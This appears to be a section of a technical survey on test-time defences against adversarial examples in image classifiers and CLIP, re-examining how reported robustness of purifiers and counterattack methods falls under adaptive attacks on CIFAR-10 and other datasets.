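A defence can change an image before classifying it, rather than averaging predictions over several copies. Some defences take gradient steps on the image, usually with the classifier's own gradients. Others pass it through a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like and so may be able to remove an attack. Both approaches have reported gains of several points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but most of those gains disappeared when researchers attacked the whole system.

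### Gradient steps on the input

A defence doesn't know the correct label, so it can't undo an attack by lowering the loss on that label. It has to optimise the input for another objective.

Hedge defence, by Wu and colleagues, adds up the cross-entropy loss for every class and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the total as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f(x+\delta),\, k)$$

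The total is 3.30 when three classes have equal probability and 6.10 when their probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The defence therefore moves the image away from uncertain predictions without specifying which class to favour. It starts from a random point and takes 20 PGD steps. Wu and colleagues expected the loss to be steeper around wrongly classified images, so that the steps would change many wrong predictions and leave most correct ones unchanged.

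Anti-adversaries, by Alfarra and colleagues, use the class that the classifier already prefers, $\hat{y}$, as the label. Two gradient steps then change the image to make the classifier more confident in that class:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(f(x'),\, \hat{y})$$

Contrastive reversal, by Mao and colleagues, uses the contrastive loss from self-supervised learning, which is small when a network gives similar features to two altered versions of the same image. An attack on the classifier tends to raise this loss too. The defence takes 40 PGD steps to lower it:

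$$\min_{\delta} \; \ell\big(t_1(x+\delta),\, t_2(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random transformations such as crops. The loss also compares the image with others, which the released code takes from the same test batch. The prediction for one image can therefore depend on the other images in its batch.

TETRA, which Blau and colleagues proposed in 2023, alters the image towards each class in turn and chooses the class that needed the smallest change. It relies on an adversarially trained classifier, whose gradients tend to produce changes that people can recognise. To fool TETRA, an attacker has to make a wrong class need the smallest change, which isn't quite the same as fooling the classifier, so perturbations computed on the classifier alone would be a weak test of TETRA.

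### Nine defences under stronger attacks

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another repeated procedure at test time. The table shows all of them except SODEF, which lowered the robust accuracy of its static model by 1.7 points. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255.

| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Time per image, relative to static |
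|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge defence | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive reversal | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Defence by Qian and colleagues | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
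| Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP) | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

None of the nine defences improved a static model that was already robust. Four of them, including SODEF, weakened theirs, and anti-adversaries left theirs unchanged. The other four raised robust accuracy, but they started from models with almost none, and all of them ended well below 44.04%, the robust accuracy of the early network of Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack.

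Some of the losses are small enough to be due to chance. If the defended and static models disagree on 100 of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 point. AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is therefore the clearest.

AID-purifier uses a second network, trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, and changes each image until it looks clean to that network. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to gain 6.7 points against perturbations transferred from the static model, but a direct attack through both networks revealed the 5.5-point loss. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 5.1. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, robust accuracy at 12/255 rose from 10.5% to 29.1% even under the direct attack. But the static model there was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training alone can reach more than 40%.

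The original evaluation of contrastive reversal used only transferred attacks. Croce and colleagues reproduced its result almost exactly, at 63.9%, and then attacked the full defence with APGD, BPDA and 16 random draws per step, which reduced robust accuracy to 58.4%. With the random seed fixed, it was 56.4%, so about 2 points of the remaining robustness seem to come from randomness. Croce and colleagues used batches of 50 images, while Mao and colleagues used 512, and the smaller batches may have weakened the defence a little.

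Closed-loop control corrects the network's internal activations instead of the image. Its designers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradient of the whole procedure was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues used only the gradient of the final forward pass, with the corrections already in place. This crude approximation lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD lowered it further to 5.6%. (The 34.5% is their own reproduction; the original paper had claimed 50%.)

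### Hedge defence on three robust models

Tests of hedge defence show that an apparent gain can depend on where the perturbations come from. Croce and colleagues added the defence to three adversarially trained models and attacked each combination in two ways. One attack transferred perturbations from the static model. The other used BPDA on a shorter version of the defence, with 5 steps instead of 20, and averaged the gradient over four random starts. They tested both sets of perturbations on the full defence.

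| Static model | Without the defence | Transferred attack | Attack on the defence | Worse of the two on each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

Under the transferred attack, the apparent gains are 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points. Counting the worse result on each image instead gives a loss of 2.0 points, no change and a gain of 0.2 points, which is two images in 1,000.

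Hedge defence can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, most easily when the image lies close to the decision boundary. Perturbations that raise the loss without fooling the static model leave images close to that boundary. An evaluation that replaces these perturbed images with clean ones, as AutoAttack does by default, misses this weakness.

### Why anti-adversaries cannot move the decision boundary

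Suppose an attack has changed a picture of a dog so that the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.55 and dog 0.45. The anti-adversary step makes the classifier more confident in cat, so the answer is still wrong. If the attack had only lowered dog to 0.51, the step would raise it again, but the answer was already right. Apart from rare numerical errors, the defended system gives every image the same label as the static model. The same perturbations therefore fool both, so their true robust accuracies must be equal.

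The step changes the scores that the attacker sees. It makes confidence high almost everywhere, so PGD has little gradient to follow and Square Attack has few useful score differences.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged that transferred attacks get around their defence, but they left them out of the evaluation that gave 79.2%. They also tried an attack that uses only the predicted label, and measured 86.0% accuracy for both the static and the defended model. Clean accuracy was 88.0%, so that attack barely worked. The defence gained nothing under two more effective attacks: RayS, which also uses only the predicted label, reduced both models to 66.6%, and APGD perturbations computed on the static model reduced both to 63.7%. The second figure is the better upper bound on the defended model's robust accuracy.

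### Adding noise and removing it again

Generative purifiers alter the input using a model of what images look like instead of the classifier's gradients. ADP, the last defence in the table of re-tests, adds random noise to an image and takes ten steps with a network trained to remove noise. It repeats this ten times and averages the classifier's predictions. Its designers attacked it with BPDA, although every step has a usable gradient. When Croce and colleagues used those gradients, averaged over 200 random draws per attack step, robust accuracy fell from the reported 69.7% to 33.7%.

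Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which does the same job with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to generate images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure first adds a limited amount of noise to the possibly attacked image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noising time $t^*$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

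On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the model's 1,000 noising steps. With a common noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90. Diffusion models usually rescale colour values to between −1 and 1. Suppose one value is 0.20, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 raises it to about 0.26. The noising multiplies this by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, five times the size of the attacker's change. It's no longer possible to tell from this one value whether there was an attack. However, the attacker has changed the image's 3,072 values in a coordinated way, so the combined effect can survive noise that would hide any single change.

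Nie and colleagues proved that noising never moves the distributions of clean and attacked images further apart. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, with one term equal to the size of the attack and two that grow with the amount of noise. These results explain why the amount of noise is a trade-off, since too little leaves the attack in place and too much removes the object in the picture. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that the limit can never be smaller than the attack itself, so the theory doesn't guarantee that purification removes an attack.

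*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that clean accuracy fell steadily as the number of noising steps rose from 30 to 300. Robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 71% to 46%

Attacking DiffPure directly requires the gradient through the whole denoising process. Ordinary backpropagation takes too much memory because it stores the intermediate results of every step. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs very little memory. With these gradients, they found DiffPure up to 5.44 points more robust than adversarial training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

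The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice small errors in the numerical solver can make the gradient inaccurate. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in 100 small steps or a few large ones, so Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shorter surrogate process and used them to attack the full one. These gradients are only approximate, but they made the attack much stronger. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate.

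Li and colleagues then computed gradients through every denoising step by recalculating intermediate results when they were needed. They used 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws at each one. The estimates for DiffPure at 8/255 now include:

| Attack | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (as first reported) | 70.64% | 71.29% |
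| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| PGD with EOT, gradients through every step | not reported | 45.83% |

Doubling the number of draws or PGD steps made no real difference to the last result. This suggests that the attack had run for long enough, but it isn't evidence that the gradients were correct.

Other purifiers lost more accuracy. GDMP, which guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the input, had 75.59% accuracy under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate attack. Without guidance, it had 38.44%. A different form of guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% but lowered robust accuracy to 6.88%. A purifier that preserves more of the input probably preserves more of the attack. DISCO predicts clean colour values with a different kind of network, and its accuracy fell from 47.18% to zero. Lee and Kim also found that direct backpropagation reduced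 SODEF's accuracy to 49.28%, below both its static model and its earlier result under transferred attacks.

### When the attacker can try more than once

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports errors in all the earlier software for computing exact gradients through diffusion purifiers. For example, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass, and for guided purifiers the software ignored how the input affects the guidance. Most attacks had also averaged too few draws, because the software purified copies of an input one at a time. Kassis and colleagues fixed these problems and used up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10.

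They also offer a different account of why purification fails. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, and what it removes depends on its input, though researchers had often treated it as a fixed filter that an attack must get past. An attack with accurate gradients can steer each denoising step so that the purifier produces an image the classifier gets wrong.

Kassis and colleagues also criticise how such attacks are usually scored. Most evaluations purify the final attacked image once and check whether the classifier gets it right. But a perturbation that succeeds on one purification in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A spammer can resubmit the same image many times, while a login system may block an attacker after a few failures.

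With corrected gradients and a score that allows for repeated attempts, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This figure isn't directly comparable with 45.83%, because a defence has to survive several purifications of each image instead of one. The single-try figure is still the relevant one for a system that classifies each image once, though it may also be too high. Kassis and colleagues report that AutoAttack with their gradients did much better than earlier attacks even when only one purification of each image was scored.

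A majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness against attacks with an ordinary perturbation budget. But smooth changes spread across neighbouring pixels brought robust accuracy to about zero, even with voting. The paper contrasts these changes with norm-bounded attacks, so the result doesn't show that robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero.

### Why AutoAttack and PGD rank defences differently

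Lee and Kim ran both attacks on adversarially trained networks and on purifiers, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their own purifier noises and denoises the input eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and averages ten such runs.

| Defence | Classifier | PGD (with EOT for purifiers) | AutoAttack | Worse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues (2021) | Smaller | 66.01% | 63.38% | 63.38% |
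| DiffPure | Smaller | 46.84% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | Smaller | 55.82% | 70.47% | 55.82% |
| Adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues (2021) | Larger | 69.03% | 66.10% | 66.10% |
| DiffPure | Larger | 51.13% | 66.06% | 51.13% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | Larger | 56.88% | 70.31% | 56.88% |

Under AutoAttack, Lee and Kim's purifier is 7 points ahead of the smaller adversarially trained network, but under PGD it is 10 points behind. Each attack overstates the robustness of one side, because AutoAttack is the stronger attack on a static network and PGD with EOT was the stronger one on these purifiers. When each defence is judged by its worse result, adversarial training is 7.6 points ahead for the smaller classifier and 9.2 for the larger one.

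AutoAttack probably does poorly here partly because the purifier is random. The loss can fall just because the noise changed, so APGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls, may shorten them too early. Randomness causes similar problems for the attacks in AutoAttack that rely on small differences in score or distance. Lee and Kim's purifier kept 89.38% accuracy under Square Attack and 89.18% under FAB, less than one percentage point below its clean accuracy of 90.16%. *DiffAttack* (2023) also attributes AutoAttack's weakness to memory limits and to gradients that vanish or explode over many denoising steps. Kassis and colleagues' result suggests that better gradients can make AutoAttack much more effective, so relying on PGD alone would be a mistake.

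Comparing each defence's worse result doesn't always favour adversarial training. Under l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, the best adversarially trained network of about the smaller classifier size had 78.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Lee and Kim's purifier had 83.59% under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim had concluded from PGD results alone that adversarial training was better in this case too. Their purifier also did better on ImageNet at 4/255, with 42.15% against adversarial training's 39.11%, but that attack used only 20 steps. Attacks with better gradients could shrink both leads, as they lowered DiffPure's accuracy between 2023 and 2024.

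### Purifying before an adversarially trained classifier

If purification removed part of an attack, a robust classifier might cope with the rest. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together, using adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim repeated the test with stronger gradients:

| Classifier | No purification | 100 noising steps | 200 noising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
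| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

Adding DiffPure lowered the stronger classifier's accuracy under attack by 10.8 points at the usual noise level and by 16.1 points with twice as many steps. This comparison overstates the classifier's accuracy without DiffPure, which is 66.10% under AutoAttack, so the loss at the usual noise level is closer to 8 points. The same correction leaves hardly any difference for TRADES, since AutoAttack had reduced a published TRADES model's accuracy to 53.08%.

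One plausible explanation is that the classifier never trained on purified images. Its features resist small changes to the original image, but the purifier makes much larger changes, which the attacker can influence. Training the classifier on attacked images that have been purified might help, but each training step would then need gradients through the purifier.

### Training the purifier against attacks

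Training can also target the purifier and leave the classifier fixed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, first damage the image by adding noise and blanking out random patches. A generative network then fills in the missing parts. They fine-tune this network with

$$L_{\text{generate}} + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{class}}$$

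where $L_{\text{generate}}$ rewards realistic images close to the original and $L_{\text{class}}$ is the fixed classifier's loss on the purified image. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. Lin and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a second network that looks for fakes. They had considered a diffusion model, but generating and training on 1,000 images took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for their generator.

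Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85% with one classifier, and a larger classifier reached 76.37%. That is higher than the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained model that Habibi and colleagues cited, but it was measured with AutoAttack on 512 images, and AutoAttack overstated the robustness of Lee and Kim's purifier by about 14 points. Lin and colleagues used PGD with EOT only for l2 attacks on a smaller classifier. In that test, at a budget of 1.0, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 63.09% to 68.75%, less than half the gain measured with AutoAttack under l-infinity attacks.

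On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, single-step FGSM reduced the fine-tuned system's accuracy to 75.20%, while 20 steps of PGD, normally the stronger attack, reduced it only to 82.03%. PGD was therefore probably following poor gradients.

The main experiments used ordinary classifiers, so they don't measure a gain over a robust static model. Lin and colleagues also combined the purifier with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and found higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. Measuring the purifier's contribution would require attacking that ResNet-18 with and without it, using the strongest attack for each.

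ADBM, by Li and colleagues, trains a diffusion model for the same purpose. DiffPure's model was trained to recover clean images from noisy copies of them, not to remove attacks. ADBM trains its model to turn a noisy attacked image into the clean original, removing a little of the attack at every step. Li and colleagues compute each attack with three steps of PGD that raise the classifier's loss on the purified image. They keep the noise fixed during this computation, which avoids averaging over many draws. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

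ADBM had 47.7% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT and full gradients at 8/255, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure with the same fast five-step denoising. ADBM was still 23 points behind the best adversarially trained network in the comparison, which had 70.72% under AutoAttack. It did better than that network against l1 and l2 attacks, which neither defence had trained on.

### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

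Some newer purifiers have much higher reported accuracy. *TARO* (2026), also diffusion-based, reaches 88.56% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under PGD with EOT. That would be 13 points above the best adversarially trained model and close to the roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people. The attack averaged over 20 random draws at each step but took only 20 steps, one tenth as many as Li and colleagues used. It also approximated the gradient through the whole purification process with a single step. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 81% under one approximate attack to 46% under full gradients, so a similar drop for TARO would not be surprising.

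*PurSAMERE* (2026) avoids much of the randomness by moving each image towards a point that a noise-removing network can reconstruct well. It reports 69.08% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier result in the same test. But BPDA left DISCO at 47% accuracy, while direct gradients reduced it to zero. Exact gradients should be easier to compute for PurSAMERE than for most purifiers because it doesn't use random noise, so a stronger test seems feasible.

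Neither figure measures a gain over a robust static model, because TARO protects an ordinary classifier and PurSAMERE trains its classifier on original and purified images, without adversarial attacks.

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes a method that keeps selected parts of the input's frequency spectrum, which represents the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. The paper discusses using Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients to attack such a system. Keeping part of the input carries the same risk as GDMP's guidance, because the attacker can place the perturbation in the parts that are kept.

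*AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses a more demanding test, with 200 PGD steps, 20 draws per step and exact gradients. But it compares its purifier with adversarial training using AutoAttack for both, a choice that favoured the purifier by 13 to 17 points in Lee and Kim's tests.

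## Test-time defences for CLIP and adversarially fine-tuned CLIP

Researchers have also applied test-time steps such as averaging and input optimisation to CLIP, a pretrained model that can classify images without training on the task. Some report much larger gains than anyone has found on CIFAR-10, with average robust accuracy as high as 81%. Most of these figures were measured against attacks that ignore the test-time step. When the attack takes the step into account, three of the best-known defences have robust accuracy between 1% and 18%.

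### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that an image and its own text get similar embeddings. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". If $f_x$ is the image's embedding and $t_i$ is the embedding of the text for class $i$, the probability of that class is

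$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(f_x, t_i)/0.01)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f_x, t_j)/0.01)}$$

The cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. If the cosine is 0.30 for dog and 0.25 for cat, dog gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the probability of cat. An attack can therefore change the answer by shifting these cosines a few hundredths. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) measured an average accuracy for CLIP on 13 datasets of 62.6% without an attack and 0.1% after ten steps of PGD at 4/255.

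### Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images

The robust fine-tuning of CLIP backbones described earlier trained a separate network for every target dataset. Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP as a zero-shot classifier uses attacked images from one dataset only, in the hope that the robustness carries over to others. There are three common methods:

- TeCoA pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards the text for its correct class.
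- PMG-AFT adds two penalties to TeCoA, both of which use the original CLIP as a guide.
- FARE uses no labels. Its attack moves an image's embedding as far as it can, and training keeps the result close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. According to *TAPT* (2024), a FARE encoder also makes larger systems built on CLIP more robust without retraining them.

In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) applied all three to CLIP using Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They then tested the models on 16 other datasets with ten-step PGD. The table gives average accuracy.

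| Model | Budget in fine-tuning | Clean | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 1/255 | 40.3% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 35.6% | not reported | 10.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 1/255 | 42.3% | 28.8% | 7.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 4/255 | 37.6% | not reported | 10.7% |
| FARE | 1/255 | 51.0% | 20.0% | 1.5% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 46.2% | not reported | 3.7% |

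Fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy on the other datasets by 10 to 26 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the training dataset, TeCoA raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 70.9%, so the encoder had partly overfitted to it. The perturbation budget used in fine-tuning also matters, so a fair test at 4/255 should use the models trained at 4/255.

### Counterattacks and averaging

Xing and colleagues proposed test-time counterattacks (TTC) as an alternative that needs no training. TTC runs PGD on the image it receives, looking for the change that moves the embedding furthest from where it is:

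$$\delta_{\text{ttc}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|f_{x+\delta} - f_x\|$$

Almost any move away from a misleading embedding might help an attacked image, but nothing in the objective favours the correct class, and moving a clean image can do harm. TTC therefore first adds random noise and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length, because Xing and colleagues found that small noise moves the embeddings of attacked images unusually little. If the relative movement is at least 0.2, TTC skips the counterattack. Otherwise it takes two steps (five against attacks at 4/255) and combines the starting noise with the perturbations from all steps, giving most weight to the last. With two steps, the weights are 2% for the starting noise, 12% for the first step and 87% for the second.

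They compared TTC with three older defences on the same 16 datasets, again under ten-step PGD attacks. One was Pérez and colleagues' averaging method, applied here to nine mirrored and cropped copies of each image.

| Defence added to CLIP | Clean | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Anti-adversaries | 57.4% | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| Hedge defence | 56.6% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
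| Averaging over copies | 61.8% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| TTC | 59.8% (56.0% with five steps) | 39.2% | 20.6% |

Averaging did surprisingly well at 1/255, scoring 41.4% on CIFAR-10 against 28.8% for TTC. Its standard deviation between runs was 3 to 4 points.

In all of these tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence, so the attacks were transferred from the static model. If the attack targeted the whole system, averaging would probably leave ordinary CLIP with almost no robustness at 4/255. Pérez and colleagues found that, under such an attack, averaging left a CIFAR-100 network trained without adversarial training with almost no robustness even at 2/255.

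Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, extended TTC to several views of the image. Their method, MAC, makes one altered copy, for example slightly rotated or blurred, and counterattacks both the original and the copy. It then averages the similarity scores. To decide how strong each counterattack should be, MAC alters the view once more and measures the relative movement $d$ of its embedding. The counterattack's weight is

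$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d - 0.7}{0.01}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. A movement of 0.69 gives a weight of 27%, 0.71 gives 73%, and 0.75 gives 99%, so in practice this is close to an on-off switch. It works in the opposite direction from TTC's rule. Small random noise moves attacked images less than clean ones, but the alterations in MAC move them more.

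Under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, computed on CLIP alone, MAC averaged 45.2% accuracy on ten datasets and TTC 6.8%. Some of that gap seems to come from the settings, because Kim and Um probably ran TTC with two counterattack steps, and Xing and colleagues recommend more for this attack. TTC's clean accuracy on ImageNet in Kim and Um's tests was 51.8%, close to the 49.4% that Xing and colleagues found with two steps and far from the 34.0% they found with five. On five other datasets, Kim and Um list TTC's results with five counterattack steps, and MAC's lead under ten steps of PGD is smaller, at 36.8% to 23.9%.

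MAC's robust accuracy was 47.4% under AutoAttack but 17.5% under an attack that used BPDA to get gradients through MAC. A longer attack, or one that averages over more random copies, could lower the accuracy further. Kim and Um also tested R-TPT, a defence that adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image, with the attack designed for MAC and measured 36.2%. This doesn't show that R-TPT is more robust than MAC, because the attack wasn't designed for R-TPT.

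### Correcting the embedding

Su and Balogh's method, ATAC, leaves the image alone and corrects its embedding. It makes five copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. For each copy $x_i$ it computes a drift, and then the mean drift:

$$d_i = f_x - f_{x_i}, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i$$

Next, it checks whether the drifts agree in direction:

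$$\tau = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \cos(d_i, \bar{d})$$

ATAC treats an image as attacked if $\tau$ is above 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees between a typical drift and the mean. For comparison, five equally long drifts at right angles to one another would give a $\tau$ of 0.45. ATAC replaces the embedding of an image it treats as attacked with $f_x + 7\bar{d}$, rescaled to length 1, and otherwise keeps $f_x$. Su and Balogh found that drifts are scattered for clean images and aligned for attacked ones, and that $\tau$ separates the two kinds of image almost perfectly when the attack is not designed to account for ATAC.

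The plus sign in the correction is probably a mistake. Mirroring and rotating are supposed to weaken the attack, so the copies should lie closer to the clean embedding. But adding $\bar{d}$ moves the embedding away from the copies. Su and Balogh's explanation only works if the correction subtracts $\bar{d}$.

Suppose an attack adds a vector $a$ to the clean embedding, and the copies differ from the original only in keeping 40% of $a$. The mean drift is then $0.6a$, and subtracting 1.67 times the drift would restore the clean embedding. Subtracting seven times the drift removes $4.2a$, which leaves the embedding at $-3.2a$ relative to the clean one. Because PGD optimises $a$ to move the embedding away from the correct class, this overshoot moves it towards that class.

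When Su and Balogh changed the colours of the copies instead of mirroring and rotating them, robust accuracy on five datasets fell from 76.6% to 2.7%.

### Why attacked images score higher than clean ones

These are some of Su and Balogh's main results under ten-step PGD at 4/255, with the attack computed on CLIP alone. PMG-AFT had the highest average among the fine-tuned models.

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | ATAC, clean | ATAC, attacked | PMG-AFT, attacked |
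|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 79.4% | 91.8% | 15.6% |
| Food101 | 83.9% | 82.9% | 96.1% | 2.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 37.3% | 66.6% | 10.4% |
| Country211 | 15.3% | 16.5% | 65.6% | 0.2% |
| Average of all 13 | 62.6% | 60.2% | 80.9% | 9.9% |

ATAC classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones on all 13 datasets, which is a standard sign of a failed attack.

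Country211 is the clearest case. The task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in, and CLIP usually gets it wrong. Yet for at least 49% of images, ATAC predicted the wrong country for the clean photograph and the right one after the attack. The extra information must have come from the perturbation. PGD uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, which therefore points away from that label, and ATAC recovers the label by reversing it. A real attacker would have no reason to perturb a photograph that CLIP already misclassifies.

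The AutoAttack results fit this explanation. AutoAttack leaves already misclassified images unchanged, so ATAC has nothing to reverse in them. On six of the datasets, ATAC scored 60.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255, close to its clean accuracy of 59.1%. It scored 81.4% under PGD on the same six.

Su and Balogh acknowledge the problem. They write that robust accuracy above clean accuracy is generally considered impossible, and they attribute it to an attack that relies too heavily on the correct label. To check this, they varied how much the attack on CLIP reveals about the label:

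| Attack on CLIP alone | ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets |
|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 81.4% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD at 4/255, stopped once CLIP is wrong | 54.1% |
| PGD that moves the embedding without using the label | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

At 127.5/255, an effective attack would reduce any classifier to guessing, but ATAC's accuracy rose. Su and Balogh say the advantage over clean accuracy disappears completely when the attack reveals less about the label. That is true of the averages, but on DTD, a set of texture photographs, ATAC still scored 49.7% when PGD stopped early, compared with about 39% on clean images.

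They also argue that ATAC must do more than exploit the label, because it keeps 35% to 54% in the last three tests. They may be right, but none of the three attacks accounts for ATAC.

### Attacks designed for ATAC

Su and Balogh then designed two attacks with full knowledge of ATAC. Both run for ten steps and replace the sharp threshold at 0.85 with a smooth one to give the attack a usable gradient. The Avoid attack is meant to make CLIP misclassify the image while keeping $\tau$ too low to start the correction. The Lure attack aligns the drifts to trigger the correction and chooses the perturbation so that the corrected embedding is wrong.

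On six datasets, ATAC's average accuracy fell from 76.7% under ordinary PGD to 24.3% under Avoid and 7.2% under Lure. Counting the worse result for each image could only lower ATAC's accuracy further, and so could more attack steps or restarts. The corresponding attacks on TTC reduced its accuracy from 16.5% to 2.8% and 1.3%.

Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining robustness as nontrivial, which is fair compared with undefended CLIP. But PMG-AFT has no test-time step, so ordinary PGD already attacks it directly, and it averages 7.6% under that attack on the same six datasets. ATAC therefore loses its apparent 71-point lead over the best fine-tuned model. It still has a large advantage on clean images, averaging 57.3% on these datasets compared with 34.1%.

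### Were the fine-tuned models a fair baseline?

Su and Balogh used fine-tuned models trained at 4/255, the same budget as in the test, so a mismatch in budgets does not explain the models' low scores. These scores match those that Xing and colleagues report for the same versions.

The models in Su and Balogh's comparison were still weak examples of their kind. *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* includes results for another TeCoA model with the same encoder design and training budget. On the ten datasets the two evaluations share, this model averages 22.3% at 4/255, while the one in Su and Balogh's comparison averages 9.8%, although the first faced a stronger attack (100 iterations of APGD with each of two losses). The most likely reason for the gap is that the stronger model trained on the full ImageNet instead of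 Tiny ImageNet. Image preparation also differed for CIFAR and STL-10, but that can't explain the gap on photographs of pets, where the scores are 33.2% and 3.7%.

Five of the datasets on which Su and Balogh ran the Lure attack also have results for the stronger TeCoA model. That model averages 14.4% on these five, more than twice ATAC's 6.1%.

### Adding a test-time step to a robust CLIP

Xing and colleagues also tested whether a test-time step could improve a CLIP model that is already robust. They added TTC to their three fine-tuned models and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 1/255, the same budget as in fine-tuning. They again computed the attack without taking TTC into account.

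| Model | Without TTC | With TTC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 26.5% | 29.1% | 2.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 28.8% | 30.8% | 2.1 |
| FARE | 20.0% | 33.9% | 13.9 |
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 2.7% | 39.2% | 36.5 |

Xing and colleagues attribute the small gains to the encoder's reduced sensitivity. Adversarial fine-tuning makes embeddings respond much less to small changes in the image, so a counterattack can't move them far. FARE keeps more of the encoder's sensitivity and gains more from TTC.

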